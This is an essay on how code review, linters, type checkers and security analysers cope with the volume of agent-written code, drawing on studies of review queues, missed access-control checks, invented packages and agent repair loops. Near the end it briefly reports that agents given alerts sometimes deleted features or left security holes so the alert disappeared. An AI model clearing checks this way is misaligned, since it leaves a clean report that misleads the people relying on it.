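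In March 2025, Microsoft announced a rewrite of the TypeScript compiler in Go and reported that it made type checking ten times faster. On the source code of its editor VS Code, about 1.5 million lines, the old compiler took 77.8 seconds and the new one 7.5. The best-known speed claim for Biome, also from its developers, is that it runs about 35 times as fast as the older formatter Prettier. That figure is for formatting and is a poor guide to linting speed. Biome's type-aware rules also slow it somewhat because they make it scan the whole project first.

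Tools can also avoid repeating work. With its cache switched on, ESLint skips files that have not changed since it last checked them. This is safe for rules that look at one file at a time, but not for rules that use types. Suppose somebody changes `saveOrder` in `orders.ts` so that it returns a promise. The checkout code that calls it now needs an `await`, but the checkout file has not changed, so a linter that skips unchanged files would keep its old, clean result. The TypeScript compiler's incremental mode handles this by recording which files depend on which and rechecking those that a change could affect.

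Whole-program security analysis is slower than linting. CodeQL, for example, has to build its database before it can run any queries. A run commonly takes minutes, and can take hours on a very large codebase, whereas a native linter often finishes in seconds. The tools do such different work that no single ratio is fair, but the gap is easily a factor of ten and often much more.

Machine time is unlikely to be the limit, because adding machines costs less than adding reviewers. For a project the size of VS Code that receives 100 changes a day, running the old compiler over the entire project for each change takes about 2.2 hours of computing a day. At 1,000 changes a day, it takes about 22 hours, which a team can spread over several machines. The new compiler reduces that total to about two hours.

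The delay matters more inside an agent's working loop. An agent that runs the type checker 20 times during one task would wait 26 minutes with the old compiler on this project and two and a half minutes with the new one. CodeQL would usually take too long to run after every edit, so a team has to run it less often or on less code. This limits how early an agent can learn about a security fault, but the team can still scan every change before the merge.

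O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, a continuous integration vendor, analysed 28 million automated workflows and found that their number had risen 59%, while the median team's throughput on its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7%. O'Reilly calls continuous integration a chokepoint, but the servers evidently ran the extra workflows. The success rate of builds had fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low, and faster servers don't shorten the wait for a person or an agent to repair a failed build. The figures cover whole workflows, including builds and tests, so they can't show whether any linter held up a merge.

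### Judging the alerts

The work of judging alerts depends on how much code arrives, how many alerts it raises and how long each one takes:

hours = (lines ÷ 1,000) × alerts per 1,000 lines × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Suppose a team produces 10,000 lines of code a day, its analysers raise 5 alerts per 1,000 lines, and a person needs 3 minutes to decide whether an alert is real. The team then gets 50 alerts a day, which take 2.5 hours to check. If agents produce ten times as much code and nothing else changes, the team gets 500 alerts a day, which take 25 hours, slightly more than three people can check in eight-hour days. To return to 2.5 hours, the team would have to cut the alerts to one per 2,000 lines or judge each one in 18 seconds.

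These assumptions are illustrative, but one company's records suggest how many developers it would take to produce 10,000 lines a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company. Its developers changed an average of 5,246 lines each per month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026, by which time AI wrote most of the code. With about 15 active days a month, the April figure is roughly 820 lines a day, so 10,000 lines would take about 12 developers. Split between them, the 2.5 hours is about 12 minutes each. At the same alert rate, each developer's load would have risen from 1.3 hours a month to 3.1, which is annoying but manageable.

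Cynthia and colleagues' study of agents' bug fixes leads to a similar number. SonarQube found about one new issue per pull request on average, though most pull requests had none. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were opening about 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. At three minutes per issue, that would mean about 2.2 hours a month. The two samples have little in common, so the agreement may be luck, but it suggests that a team with a well-chosen set of rules can keep up with its alerts if its output doubles. It probably can't if output rises tenfold, because the 12 developers would then each spend two hours a day on alerts.

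Noisy rules make the checking of alerts fall behind much sooner. If only one alert in five is real, the team in the example spends two of its 2.5 hours on false alarms. People stop reading alerts from such tools, as Google's engineers did with several analysers, so in practice the team would never spend 25 hours a day checking them. The alerts would pile up unread or somebody would switch off the rules, so this step can fail without causing any visible delay.

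A team can hand most alerts straight back to the agent, because each one identifies a rule and a location in the code. In review, somebody still has to decide whether to merge the change as a whole.

### Why a queue grows faster than its load

If a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 7, it has 30% of its capacity to spare. Changes still wait, because they arrive in clusters and some take much longer to review than others. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday morning cannot save that time for Thursday afternoon, when five changes arrive together.

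The simplest mathematical model of this is the *M/M/1 queue*, in which one server handles jobs that arrive at random and take a random time each. If the server can handle μ jobs a day and λ arrive, with λ smaller than μ, the mean time from a job's arrival to its completion is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The time depends on spare capacity, so it rises steeply as that capacity runs out. The table is based on an assumed capacity of 10 changes per eight-hour working day.

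| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time from submission to end of review | Mean number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1 |
| 7 | 70% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2.3 |
| 8.61 | 86% | 5 hours 45 minutes | 6.2 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 16 hours | 19 |

A 23% increase, from 7 changes a day to 8.61, cuts the spare capacity from 3 changes a day to 1.39, so the mean time more than doubles. At 10 or more changes a day, the queue keeps growing.

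Real review differs from this illustration in several ways. Teams have more than one reviewer, which reduces the effect at moderate loads. The illustration also depends on the average review time staying the same however long the queue is. Agents could increase that time by submitting larger changes. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, based on the vendor's own customers, puts the median pull request at 44 lines in July 2025 and 72 in June 2026, a rise of 64% rather than a near doubling. Reviewers can reduce the time by reading less carefully.

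### Review times at more than 700 companies

The 23% in the example comes from a study by Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026). They compared each firm's activity before and after it adopted AI tools, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The data cover 300 million work events at more than 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which cites Ars Technica.

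After firms introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The mean time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, which TechRadar's summary wrongly gives as 49%, and the share of pull requests for which they requested changes almost doubled. The proportion of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%.

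These figures come from press accounts of the later version of the paper. A preliminary version had a smaller sample, 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and Jellyfish's own description of it is more positive. Pull requests were moving through the process faster, and code quality did not seem to suffer. Jellyfish (2026) announced its joint research with Harvard on 17 March, so the preliminary version probably dates from around then, before the later dataset was complete. The results may differ because the later figures separate agents from assistants that complete code as a person types, while the earlier description groups AI coding tools together. Some of the faster movement may also have been in Jellyfish's wider customer data and not a finding of the Harvard study.

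Some of the delay in the later results would probably have appeared even if volume had stayed the same, because the doubling in requests for changes suggests that the work also got harder to approve. In the M/M/1 queue model, a 23% rise in arrivals does produce a 49% rise in time if the server was about 59% busy beforehand. But this fit is poor evidence that volume alone explains the delay, because two other things changed. The firms put more people on review, which should have shortened the wait, and the changes needed more correction, which lengthened it. Time to merge also includes the hours an author spends responding to comments.

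Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant change in how many tasks and larger features the firms completed, as recorded in systems such as Jira. They also found no change in the size or complexity of those tasks. An insignificant result doesn't prove that the true effect is zero, and many of the firms had adopted agents only recently. Still, 23% more pull requests with no detectable rise in finished work is disappointing. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* quotes a senior engineer from the study, whose explanation is that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, and speeding up the coding moves it elsewhere.

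AI reviewers could in principle shorten the review queue. By March 2026, 80% of the firms had some form of AI review, but according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), people still wrote about 77% of the review comments.

### From lines of code to released software

A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), finds the same loss between writing code and delivering it. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through successive generations of AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately, which would distort a comparison with contemporaries.

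The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories touched | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

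The often-quoted increases of 180% for commits and 30% for releases are the paper's estimates for all the tools together. The paper separately estimates that interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. To see what it implies, take a single stage with equal weights (an assumption made here for simplicity), where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1:

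output = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *C* grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and more code would not raise it noticeably further. Under these conditions, most of the benefit of the agents comes from the first doubling. Raising output much beyond that requires more human capacity or a tool that takes over some of the human work.

Most of the shrinkage in the table, from 17.3 times to 2.5 times, happens between lines of code and pull requests. Review is unlikely to explain that part, because reviewers normally see a change only after somebody opens a pull request. Agents may write longer code for the same feature, or developers may throw much of it away. Review can explain only some of the remaining drop, from 2.5 to 1.3. Testing and planning may also contribute, a project may not want to publish new versions more often, and a release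 can contain more than it used to. The study supports the idea of a human bottleneck somewhere after the code is written, but Chen and Stratton's data are better evidence that the bottleneck is in review.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The data don't cover software that companies write for internal use, which presumably accounts for much of agents' work.

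### How one company doubled its output

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the queue was not allowed to grow. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the tools and did not cap their use. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

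The company reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of the increase, because other things at the company changed too. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, with most of the gain coming from accumulated use and little from the first month. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI and two stricter statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, one of them not statistically significant.

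The evidence suggests that engineers did not split their work into smaller pieces to raise their pull request count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the count, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall.

Because the workforce had also grown, the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Review times lengthened at first, and at the peak in 2025 the slowest tenth of pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. That figure later fell, but reviewers had not caught up. For pull requests with at least one comment from a person, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.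 The overall figure recovered because more pull requests were merged without a comment from a person.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because they apply to a much larger total. If the earlier shares held in the baseline period, the number of the company's pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, but this was far less than the agents' output required. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

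A doubling in approvals without comment, while the number of written reviews stays the same, is what one would expect from reviewers who have run out of time. Any one of those approvals may still be careful, since an experienced reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to say about it.

The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the company's AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. This suggests that reviewers spent longer on AI-written changes without sending them back more often, a milder effect than the near doubling in requests for changes that Chen and Stratton found. The labeled pull requests may involve more complicated work, so AI authorship may not be the cause of the delay.

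### Did more faults get through?

At this company, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that cancel an earlier change, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more bad changes into the codebase, the share of reverts should have risen.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after it was merged. In the seven days after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature there. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so these authors seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

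This is the best evidence against alarm. It suggests that much of the human review the company dropped had not been preventing serious faults, or that automated checks and other safeguards caught what the reviewers would have caught. A team that insisted on full human review of every small change would delay its work, and these data give little reason to expect fewer reverts as a result.

Reverts are limited evidence of quality because they happen only if somebody notices the fault, and noticing faults is partly what review is for. People tend to notice crashes and broken pages within days, but may take years to notice a security hole or a slow decline in the structure of the code. The seven-day test matched fixes by author and repository, not by the lines they changed. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say they cannot rule out more defects, more incidents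 or worse maintainability. They also regard the company as close to an ideal case, with many new repositories and generous budgets. In its older code, the gain from AI was small and not statistically significant.

### When nobody joins the queue

Open-source projects often skip explicit review of AI-assisted code rather than fall behind on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that pull requests from people working with AI closed faster on average than those from people or AI systems working alone, and that most of these joint pull requests closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code had their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When no AI was involved, these contributors waited longer than core members.

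This need not contradict the 20% delay that He and colleagues found, because they measured from the first human review to the merge, and a change that no human reviews has no such delay. Average merge times can therefore improve while reviewers fall further behind, and a team that watches only the average would not notice the reviewers' delay.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 open GitHub repositories maintained by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal review from somebody other than the author, the same as in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small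 number of very prolific contributors account for it.

Contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, had the lowest review rates. In the full population, other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% for the same group in early 2024. They already got less review than everyone else before they had agents, so agents can't be the whole explanation. A project whose overall review rate looks healthy may still have one or two people whose code hardly anyone else reads, and they are likely to be the people who produce the most code.

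## Which defects do the tools miss, and why?

When people read less of the code before a merge, they rely more on a clean report from the analysers. An analyser raises an alert only if somebody has supplied a rule and the code contains something that rule can match. The table groups the defects that analysers commonly miss by which condition is not met, with an example of each from the shop in the earlier sections.

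| Cause of the miss | Example from the shop | What the analyser lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A check is absent | Any customer can open any invoice | A pattern to match, because the fault is code that nobody wrote |
| The project has its own rule | A request handler talks to the database directly | The rule |
| The agent misread the task | A list of overdue invoices includes those due today | What the person who asked for the list meant |
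| Several files repeat the same logic | One file rounds tax per item, another per order | The information that the two results must agree |
| A package does not exist or is hostile | The code installs a PDF package that an attacker published | Knowledge of who published the package and what it does |

The categories overlap. A missing ownership check, for instance, also breaks a project rule, because each application decides for itself who may see what.

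### An invoice that any customer can open

Suppose an agent has written the handler that shows customers their invoices. The code closely follows a Python example in *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026):

```ts
app.get("/invoices/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const invoice = await invoices.findOne({
    id: Number(req.params.id),
  });
  if (!invoice) return res.sendStatus(404);
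  res.json(invoice);
});
```

The function `requireLogin` turns away visitors who have not logged in. The handler then reads the invoice number from the web address, fetches that invoice and returns it. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address gets somebody else's invoice.

A linter reports nothing here because the code awaits its promise, uses every variable and calls no forbidden function. The type checker also accepts the code, because it passes `findOne` a number, as required, and handles the case where no invoice exists. The type checker can't detect that the invoice may belong to another customer, because all customers' invoices have the same type.

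Taint analysis follows the invoice number from the request to the database. The injection rule correctly raises no alert, because the handler converts the value to a number and the database library sends it separately from the query.

The fix is one line:

```ts
  const invoice = await invoices.findOne({
    id: Number(req.params.id),
    accountId: req.user.accountId, // the missing line
  });
```

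Now the database returns an invoice only if it also belongs to the logged-in user's account. Anyone else gets the same "not found" response they would get for an invoice that does not exist.

Security specialists call this kind of fault *broken access control*. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks web security risks, has put it first since 2021 (Yang, Kang and colleagues, *Suspected Until Inspected*, 2026).

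### Why a general rule cannot find the missing line

A rule could report every handler that looks up a record by a number from the request, but many of its alerts would be false. Duarte and colleagues note that the same handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. Even in the shop, the handler would be safe if other code already stopped customers from reaching invoices they don't own.

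Yang and colleagues list five forms this other code can take: comparing the record's owner with the caller, restricting the query as above, calling a permission function, checking that the record belongs to another record the caller may use, and allowing only certain roles. Each form looks different in each language and framework, and the check may be several files away from the handler. According to Yang and colleagues, general-purpose analysers either cover single frameworks or leave each project to write its own rules.

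Finding a check is not enough either, because the check may not restrict anything. Yang and colleagues found such a case in a popular business intelligence platform, where users can delete the access tokens that let their scripts use the service. Much simplified, the code did this:

```ts
if (cannotDelete({ owner: caller.id, tokenId })) {
  throw new ForbiddenError();
}
await tokens.delete(tokenId);
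```

The code checks whether the caller may delete a token that belongs to the caller, which is always true. It should have read the owner from the stored token. As written, any user who learned the identifier of somebody else's token could delete it. A rule that flags deletions with no preceding permission check would raise no alert here, because the code does contain a check.

Duarte and colleagues tested existing tools on 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. This may slightly understate what the tools can do, because if some of the projects already ran them, developers would have fixed any faults the tools could find before they became published vulnerabilities. Still, the result fits the explanation that the tools' rules lack the information they need. Much of that information was in the source code, since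 the researchers' own tool found 19 of the 30 by using a language model to work out what each handler should allow.

### Missing steps inside one function

An omission can also go undetected even when the relevant code is only a few lines long. Suppose an agent stores customers' passwords as hashes, scrambled values that cannot be directly reversed. The code should also add a *salt*, a random value that differs for each customer. Without it, two customers with the same password have the same hash, and an attacker can test each guess against the whole database at once. The program still works and passes its tests without a salt, because logins succeed either way.

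In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) studied programs that work but fail a security test. They generated code with 12 language models for 899 tasks, tried a few more models and agents on 80 of those tasks, and tested the results for both function and security. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) were insecure. Four analysers (Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder) together raised an alert of the relevant kind on 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones.

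These two rates are so close that the analysers' output is of little help in judging whether any one program is secure. If they hold for all the working programs, an alert raises the chance that a program is insecure from 37% to about 43%, and a clean report lowers it by less than one percentage point. On another benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues found that analysers flagged only about 5% of insecure programs.

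Rahman and colleagues argue that the typical fault in such programs is an omission. That would explain the low detection rate, but the 15% also covers programs with a dangerous call that a rule could match, so it doesn't show how many of the misses are due to omissions. Some of the security tests are also demanding. In the category on limits to memory and other resource use, 98% of the tasks tested a limit that the instructions never mentioned, so neither an analyser nor a human programmer could have known it.

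The share of insecure programs depends heavily on the model. It was between 24% and 60% for the 11 open models, but 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested on only 80 tasks. The two agents they tested left about a third of their working programs insecure, but both ran on small open models, so this result is weak evidence about leading agents. About nine in ten programs came from a single collection of Python tasks.

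To detect an omission, a tool needs some expectation of what the code should contain. SPLASH gets one from a language model. It shows the model a finished program twice, asking once for a security review and once for a style review, and measures how likely the model would be to reproduce each *token* (a word or part of a word) of the existing code. The difference for each token is its *audit pressure*:

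pressure = log(probability under style review) − log(probability under security review)

In one example, a program passes a user's formula to `eval`. The model gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51% under style review but less than 1% under security review, where a safer way to read the formula was more likely. The pressure, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, is at least 3.9. If a check is missing, the pressure appears at the start of the next line, where the model would have begun to insert the check.

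The method ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. But the researchers used alerts from static analysers to decide which statement was vulnerable, so they could include only faults that the analysers had located. They acknowledge that this under-represents missing checks. A second test avoided the problem by using 808 pairs of secure and insecure reference programs. The method ranked a line that differed between the two programs first in 77% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

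### Rules that nobody gave the tool

ESLint can enforce the shop's rule against direct database access only after somebody has written it as a lint rule. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested what happens when nobody has. Most of the study concerns whether agents repair faults that a checker reports to them, but one part measures only detection.

Wynter prepared 30 pull requests for ten widely used open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Each added a small, plausible feature in the project's style. Twenty-five contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct.

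| Class of defect | Example | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | A renamed function that other code still calls by its old name | 3 |
| Project convention | Console output in code that should not print anything | 8 |
| Architecture rule | A data module that imports a web route, or a new command without its required test | 9 |
| Two or three defects from different classes | | 5 |
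| No defect | | 5 |

Wynter then ran nine free tools with default or standard settings and no project-specific rules. A tool got credit if it reported something within three lines of the defect, or anywhere in the file if the defect was a missing test. Wynter checked each match by hand and rejected three that were about a different problem.

| Tool | Defects in languages it covers | Found |
|---|---|---|
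| Rust build with Clippy, Rust's linter | 10 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 31 | 2 |
| SonarQube Community | 9 | 1 |
| Pylint | 7 | 1 |
| Ruff | 7 | 0 |
| clang-tidy | 12 | 0 |
| Cppcheck | 12 | 0 |
| ESLint | 1 | 0 |
| PMD | 1 | 0 |
| All nine together | 31 | 8 |

The individual counts add up to ten because some defects raised alerts in two tools.

The Rust build did best partly because Rust projects can put some of their rules into the build settings for the compiler to enforce. This caught two of the planted defects. One used Rust's standard library in a package whose settings forbid it, and the other used `unsafe`, a keyword that permits operations the compiler cannot check, where the settings ruled that out. Three more defects made one package depend on another that already depended on it. Rust's build tool rejects such loops, but it would have accepted a forbidden dependency that didn't create one.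 The sixth defect the build caught was a broken rename, which does not compile.

The second reason is how Wynter ran the comparison. Wynter compiled the Rust projects but tested detection in the other languages with linters and similar tools, and acknowledges that building the Java project would have caught a broken rename there. Part of the gap between Rust and the other languages therefore comes from using a compiler only for Rust.

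CodeAssure, a commercial checker, detected all 31 defects, seven of them only partly. In one Python pull request, it reported one of four broken calls, whereas Pylint reported all four. Wynter's company makes CodeAssure, and the tool was configured with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Wynter therefore says that the comparison shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is a better general-purpose analyser.

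For the same reason, we can't use 8 out of 31 to estimate how many of an agent's mistakes the free tools would catch. Wynter chose the defects, and 17 of the 20 pull requests with a single defect broke a convention or an architecture rule. The tools would have scored much better on a set with more missing `await`s and misspelled names. ESLint and PMD scored zero, but each was tested on only one defect, and clang-tidy ran without the projects' build configuration, which limits what it can analyse. The study does show fairly clearly that a default rule set contains almost none of what a particular project requires.

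### A wrong reading of the task

An agent may also follow every rule and build the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's owner asks for a list of overdue invoices, and the agent includes those due today. The program would be correct if "overdue" included invoices due today, so the code alone doesn't show the fault.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about security, but it also gives some idea of how often agents' code does something other than what was intended. The researchers collected 105 cases from 41 C and C++ projects in which a person had added a feature and unknowingly introduced a memory-safety vulnerability. They restored each project to its state just before that change and asked agents to add the same feature, described in about 200 words.

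The researchers checked each result by running the project's tests to see whether the new code behaved like the human version, running a program known to trigger the original vulnerability, and scanning the change with Semgrep for new vulnerabilities. The best combination was SWE-agent with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Result for the best agent | Share | Tasks out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure | 23.8% | 25 |
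| Correct, but with the original vulnerability or a new Semgrep alert | 22.9% | 24 |
| Functionally incorrect | 53.3% | 56 |

The headline figure of 23.8% reflects more than security, because more than half of the agent's attempts failed before security was considered. Semgrep's false alarms may have lowered the score further. The researchers examined 120 of the flagged programs from all the agents and found no vulnerability in about half.

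The figure also doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do. The researchers selected only cases where the human solution contained a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

Static analysis can catch some of the incorrect attempts. For SWE-agent and a similar agent, OpenHands, roughly 40% of the functional failures were code that did not compile, which a compiler reports. Another 40% or so compiled but failed a test. In those cases the agent may have misread the 200-word description, made a logic error, or chosen a reasonable behaviour that the description did not rule out. The benchmark results don't show which of these happened, but a static analyser may find nothing to report in any of the three cases.

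### The same logic in two files

An agent that doesn't find an existing function may write its own version. Suppose a shop charges 19% tax and a customer buys three items at €1.35 each. The file that produces the invoice calculates the tax on each item, rounds it to €0.26 and gets €0.78 in tax. Another file, written for the accounts, calculates the tax on the full €4.05 and rounds it to €0.77. Both methods are sensible and both files pass every check, but the invoice and the accounts differ by a cent.

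Some analysers, including SonarQube and PMD, detect copied code by comparing sequences of tokens, so they can find a block that an agent has pasted into a second file. They miss two calculations that serve the same purpose but work differently, and those are the ones that produce different results.

Repeated logic also makes missing checks more likely. When each handler has its own copy of the ownership check instead of calling a shared function that includes it, every new handler is another chance to forget the check, and the applications that Duarte and colleagues collected had a median of 220 routes. It is unclear how often agents repeat logic in this way. Cynthia and colleagues found that repeated text strings were the most common issue in agents' bug fixes, but those are a much smaller problem than repeated business rules.

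### Packages that do not exist, and packages that should not

Most programs use packages that other people have published in a *registry*, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name a package that does not exist. As long as nobody publishes a package under that name, the fault is easy to find, because the installation fails and the type checker reports an import it cannot resolve.

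The danger begins when an attacker registers the invented name, an attack called *slopsquatting*. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Once the package exists, the installation succeeds and the import resolves. The project's linter normally examines only the project's own code, so it doesn't inspect the package. The package can also run code during installation, before any analyser has started.

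Spracklen and colleagues first measured how often models name nonexistent packages, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% of those named by open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, and checked the names against the live registries that November. The rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for this model.

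Invented packages are hard to count because a package's import name can differ from its name in the registry. Python code that uses the package PyYAML, for example, imports it as `yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct import statements as inventions. A checker that looks up every imported name in the registry would raise false alarms for the same reason.

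Attackers do not seem to be exploiting invented package names on a large scale yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the others. But all five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

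Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it. The rates therefore leave out the most dangerous case, in which a model suggests a plausible name that an attacker already owns. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names made up by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes, so checking that a package exists is not enough. The proportion may be lower in ordinary use, because some of the prompts deliberately tried to provoke such mistakes.

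These experiments tested models that answered without looking anything up. A coding agent can search the registry, read the documentation and see when an installation fails. These checks should catch many of the harmless invented packages, but not necessarily a hostile package, because it exists and may have convincing documentation.

### How far custom rules and stricter settings can go

Wynter ran the tools with their default rules, but teams can add their own. The Rust compiler caught violations of rules that were already in the build settings, and CodeAssure detected all 31 planted defects at least in part once it had the projects' rules. Automatic checks can therefore detect these defects, but the free tools lacked the rules to do so.

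Conventions and architecture rules are the easiest checks to add. A linter can forbid console output in certain folders or imports from one layer into another, and a short script can reject a new command that arrives without a test file. An empty test file would still pass, because the script checks only that the file exists.

Somebody who knows the project has to supply these rules. Wynter points out that they are often written only in contributor guides, or not written down at all. An agent can quickly turn a written guide into lint rules, but a person still has to confirm that each rule is right and name its exceptions. If a rule is unwritten, the team often discovers that it needs the rule only after somebody has broken it.

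Missing checks are harder to reach, but a team can sometimes turn the absence into an error that the type checker reports. The shop could allow access to invoices only through this function:

```ts
export function findInvoice(
  id: number,
  owner: AccountId,
): Promise<Invoice | null>
```

A handler that leaves out the owner no longer compiles. A handler could still pass the wrong account, such as one the visitor typed into the web address, so the team would let only the login code create `AccountId` values. A type assertion can still bypass this protection, and Lee and colleagues found that agents add more type assertions than people do. Staff who handle complaints also need to open any customer's invoice, which requires a second function without the owner restriction, and the type checker cannot tell whether a handler uses the right function. Still, this design would have prevented the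 original mistake, and the team needs to add only one function and one import rule.

The same approach helps with repeated logic. If one function calculates tax, a rule can forbid other files from using the tax rate directly. However, the team has to know about the duplication first, and a rule that matches the name of the rate would miss a calculation where an agent wrote 0.19 instead.

A team can block every package that is not on an approved list. This stops both invented package names and malicious packages, provided that the agent cannot edit the list. Whoever approves each package then has to judge its publisher and code, because the fact that a package exists is little evidence that it is safe.

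Rules written in advance cannot catch a misread task. The shop could add a rule that an invoice becomes overdue the day after it is due, but someone would first have to notice the ambiguity, and anyone who noticed it would have put the definition in the request.

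## What happens when an agent receives the warning?

An agent can act on an alert seconds after writing the faulty line, and it doesn't tire of them. This makes strict rules more practical than when people had to clear every alert by hand. But an alert disappears once the code no longer fits the pattern the rule looks for, even if the fault remains. In recent experiments, agents repaired two to three times as many violations of project rules when a checker flagged them. Agents and models also deleted features, broke working programs and left security holes in code that no longer raised an alert.

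### From alert to revision

Suppose an agent writes the shop's checkout function and forgets the `await` before `saveOrder`. Many coding agents support *hooks*, commands that run automatically at a set moment, such as after every edit. If a hook runs ESLint with typed rules, the result is a loop:

1. The agent saves `checkout.ts`, which triggers the linter.
2. The hook adds the linter's output to the agent's conversation. The message gives the line, the rule's name and the ways to satisfy it.
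3. The agent revises the file, which triggers the linter again.
4. The loop stops when the linter reports nothing or the agent has used up a fixed number of attempts.

The limit in step 4 matters because an agent can't clear some alerts without changing what the program is supposed to do.

The linter can also run earlier or later than this. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after each line a model wrote, whenever the unfinished program was valid code. This used few extra tokens, but with a fast model the repeated scans made the work take 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. *LLMLOOP* (2026) runs the analyser PMD later, sending its alerts to the model only after getting the code to compile and then to pass the given tests.

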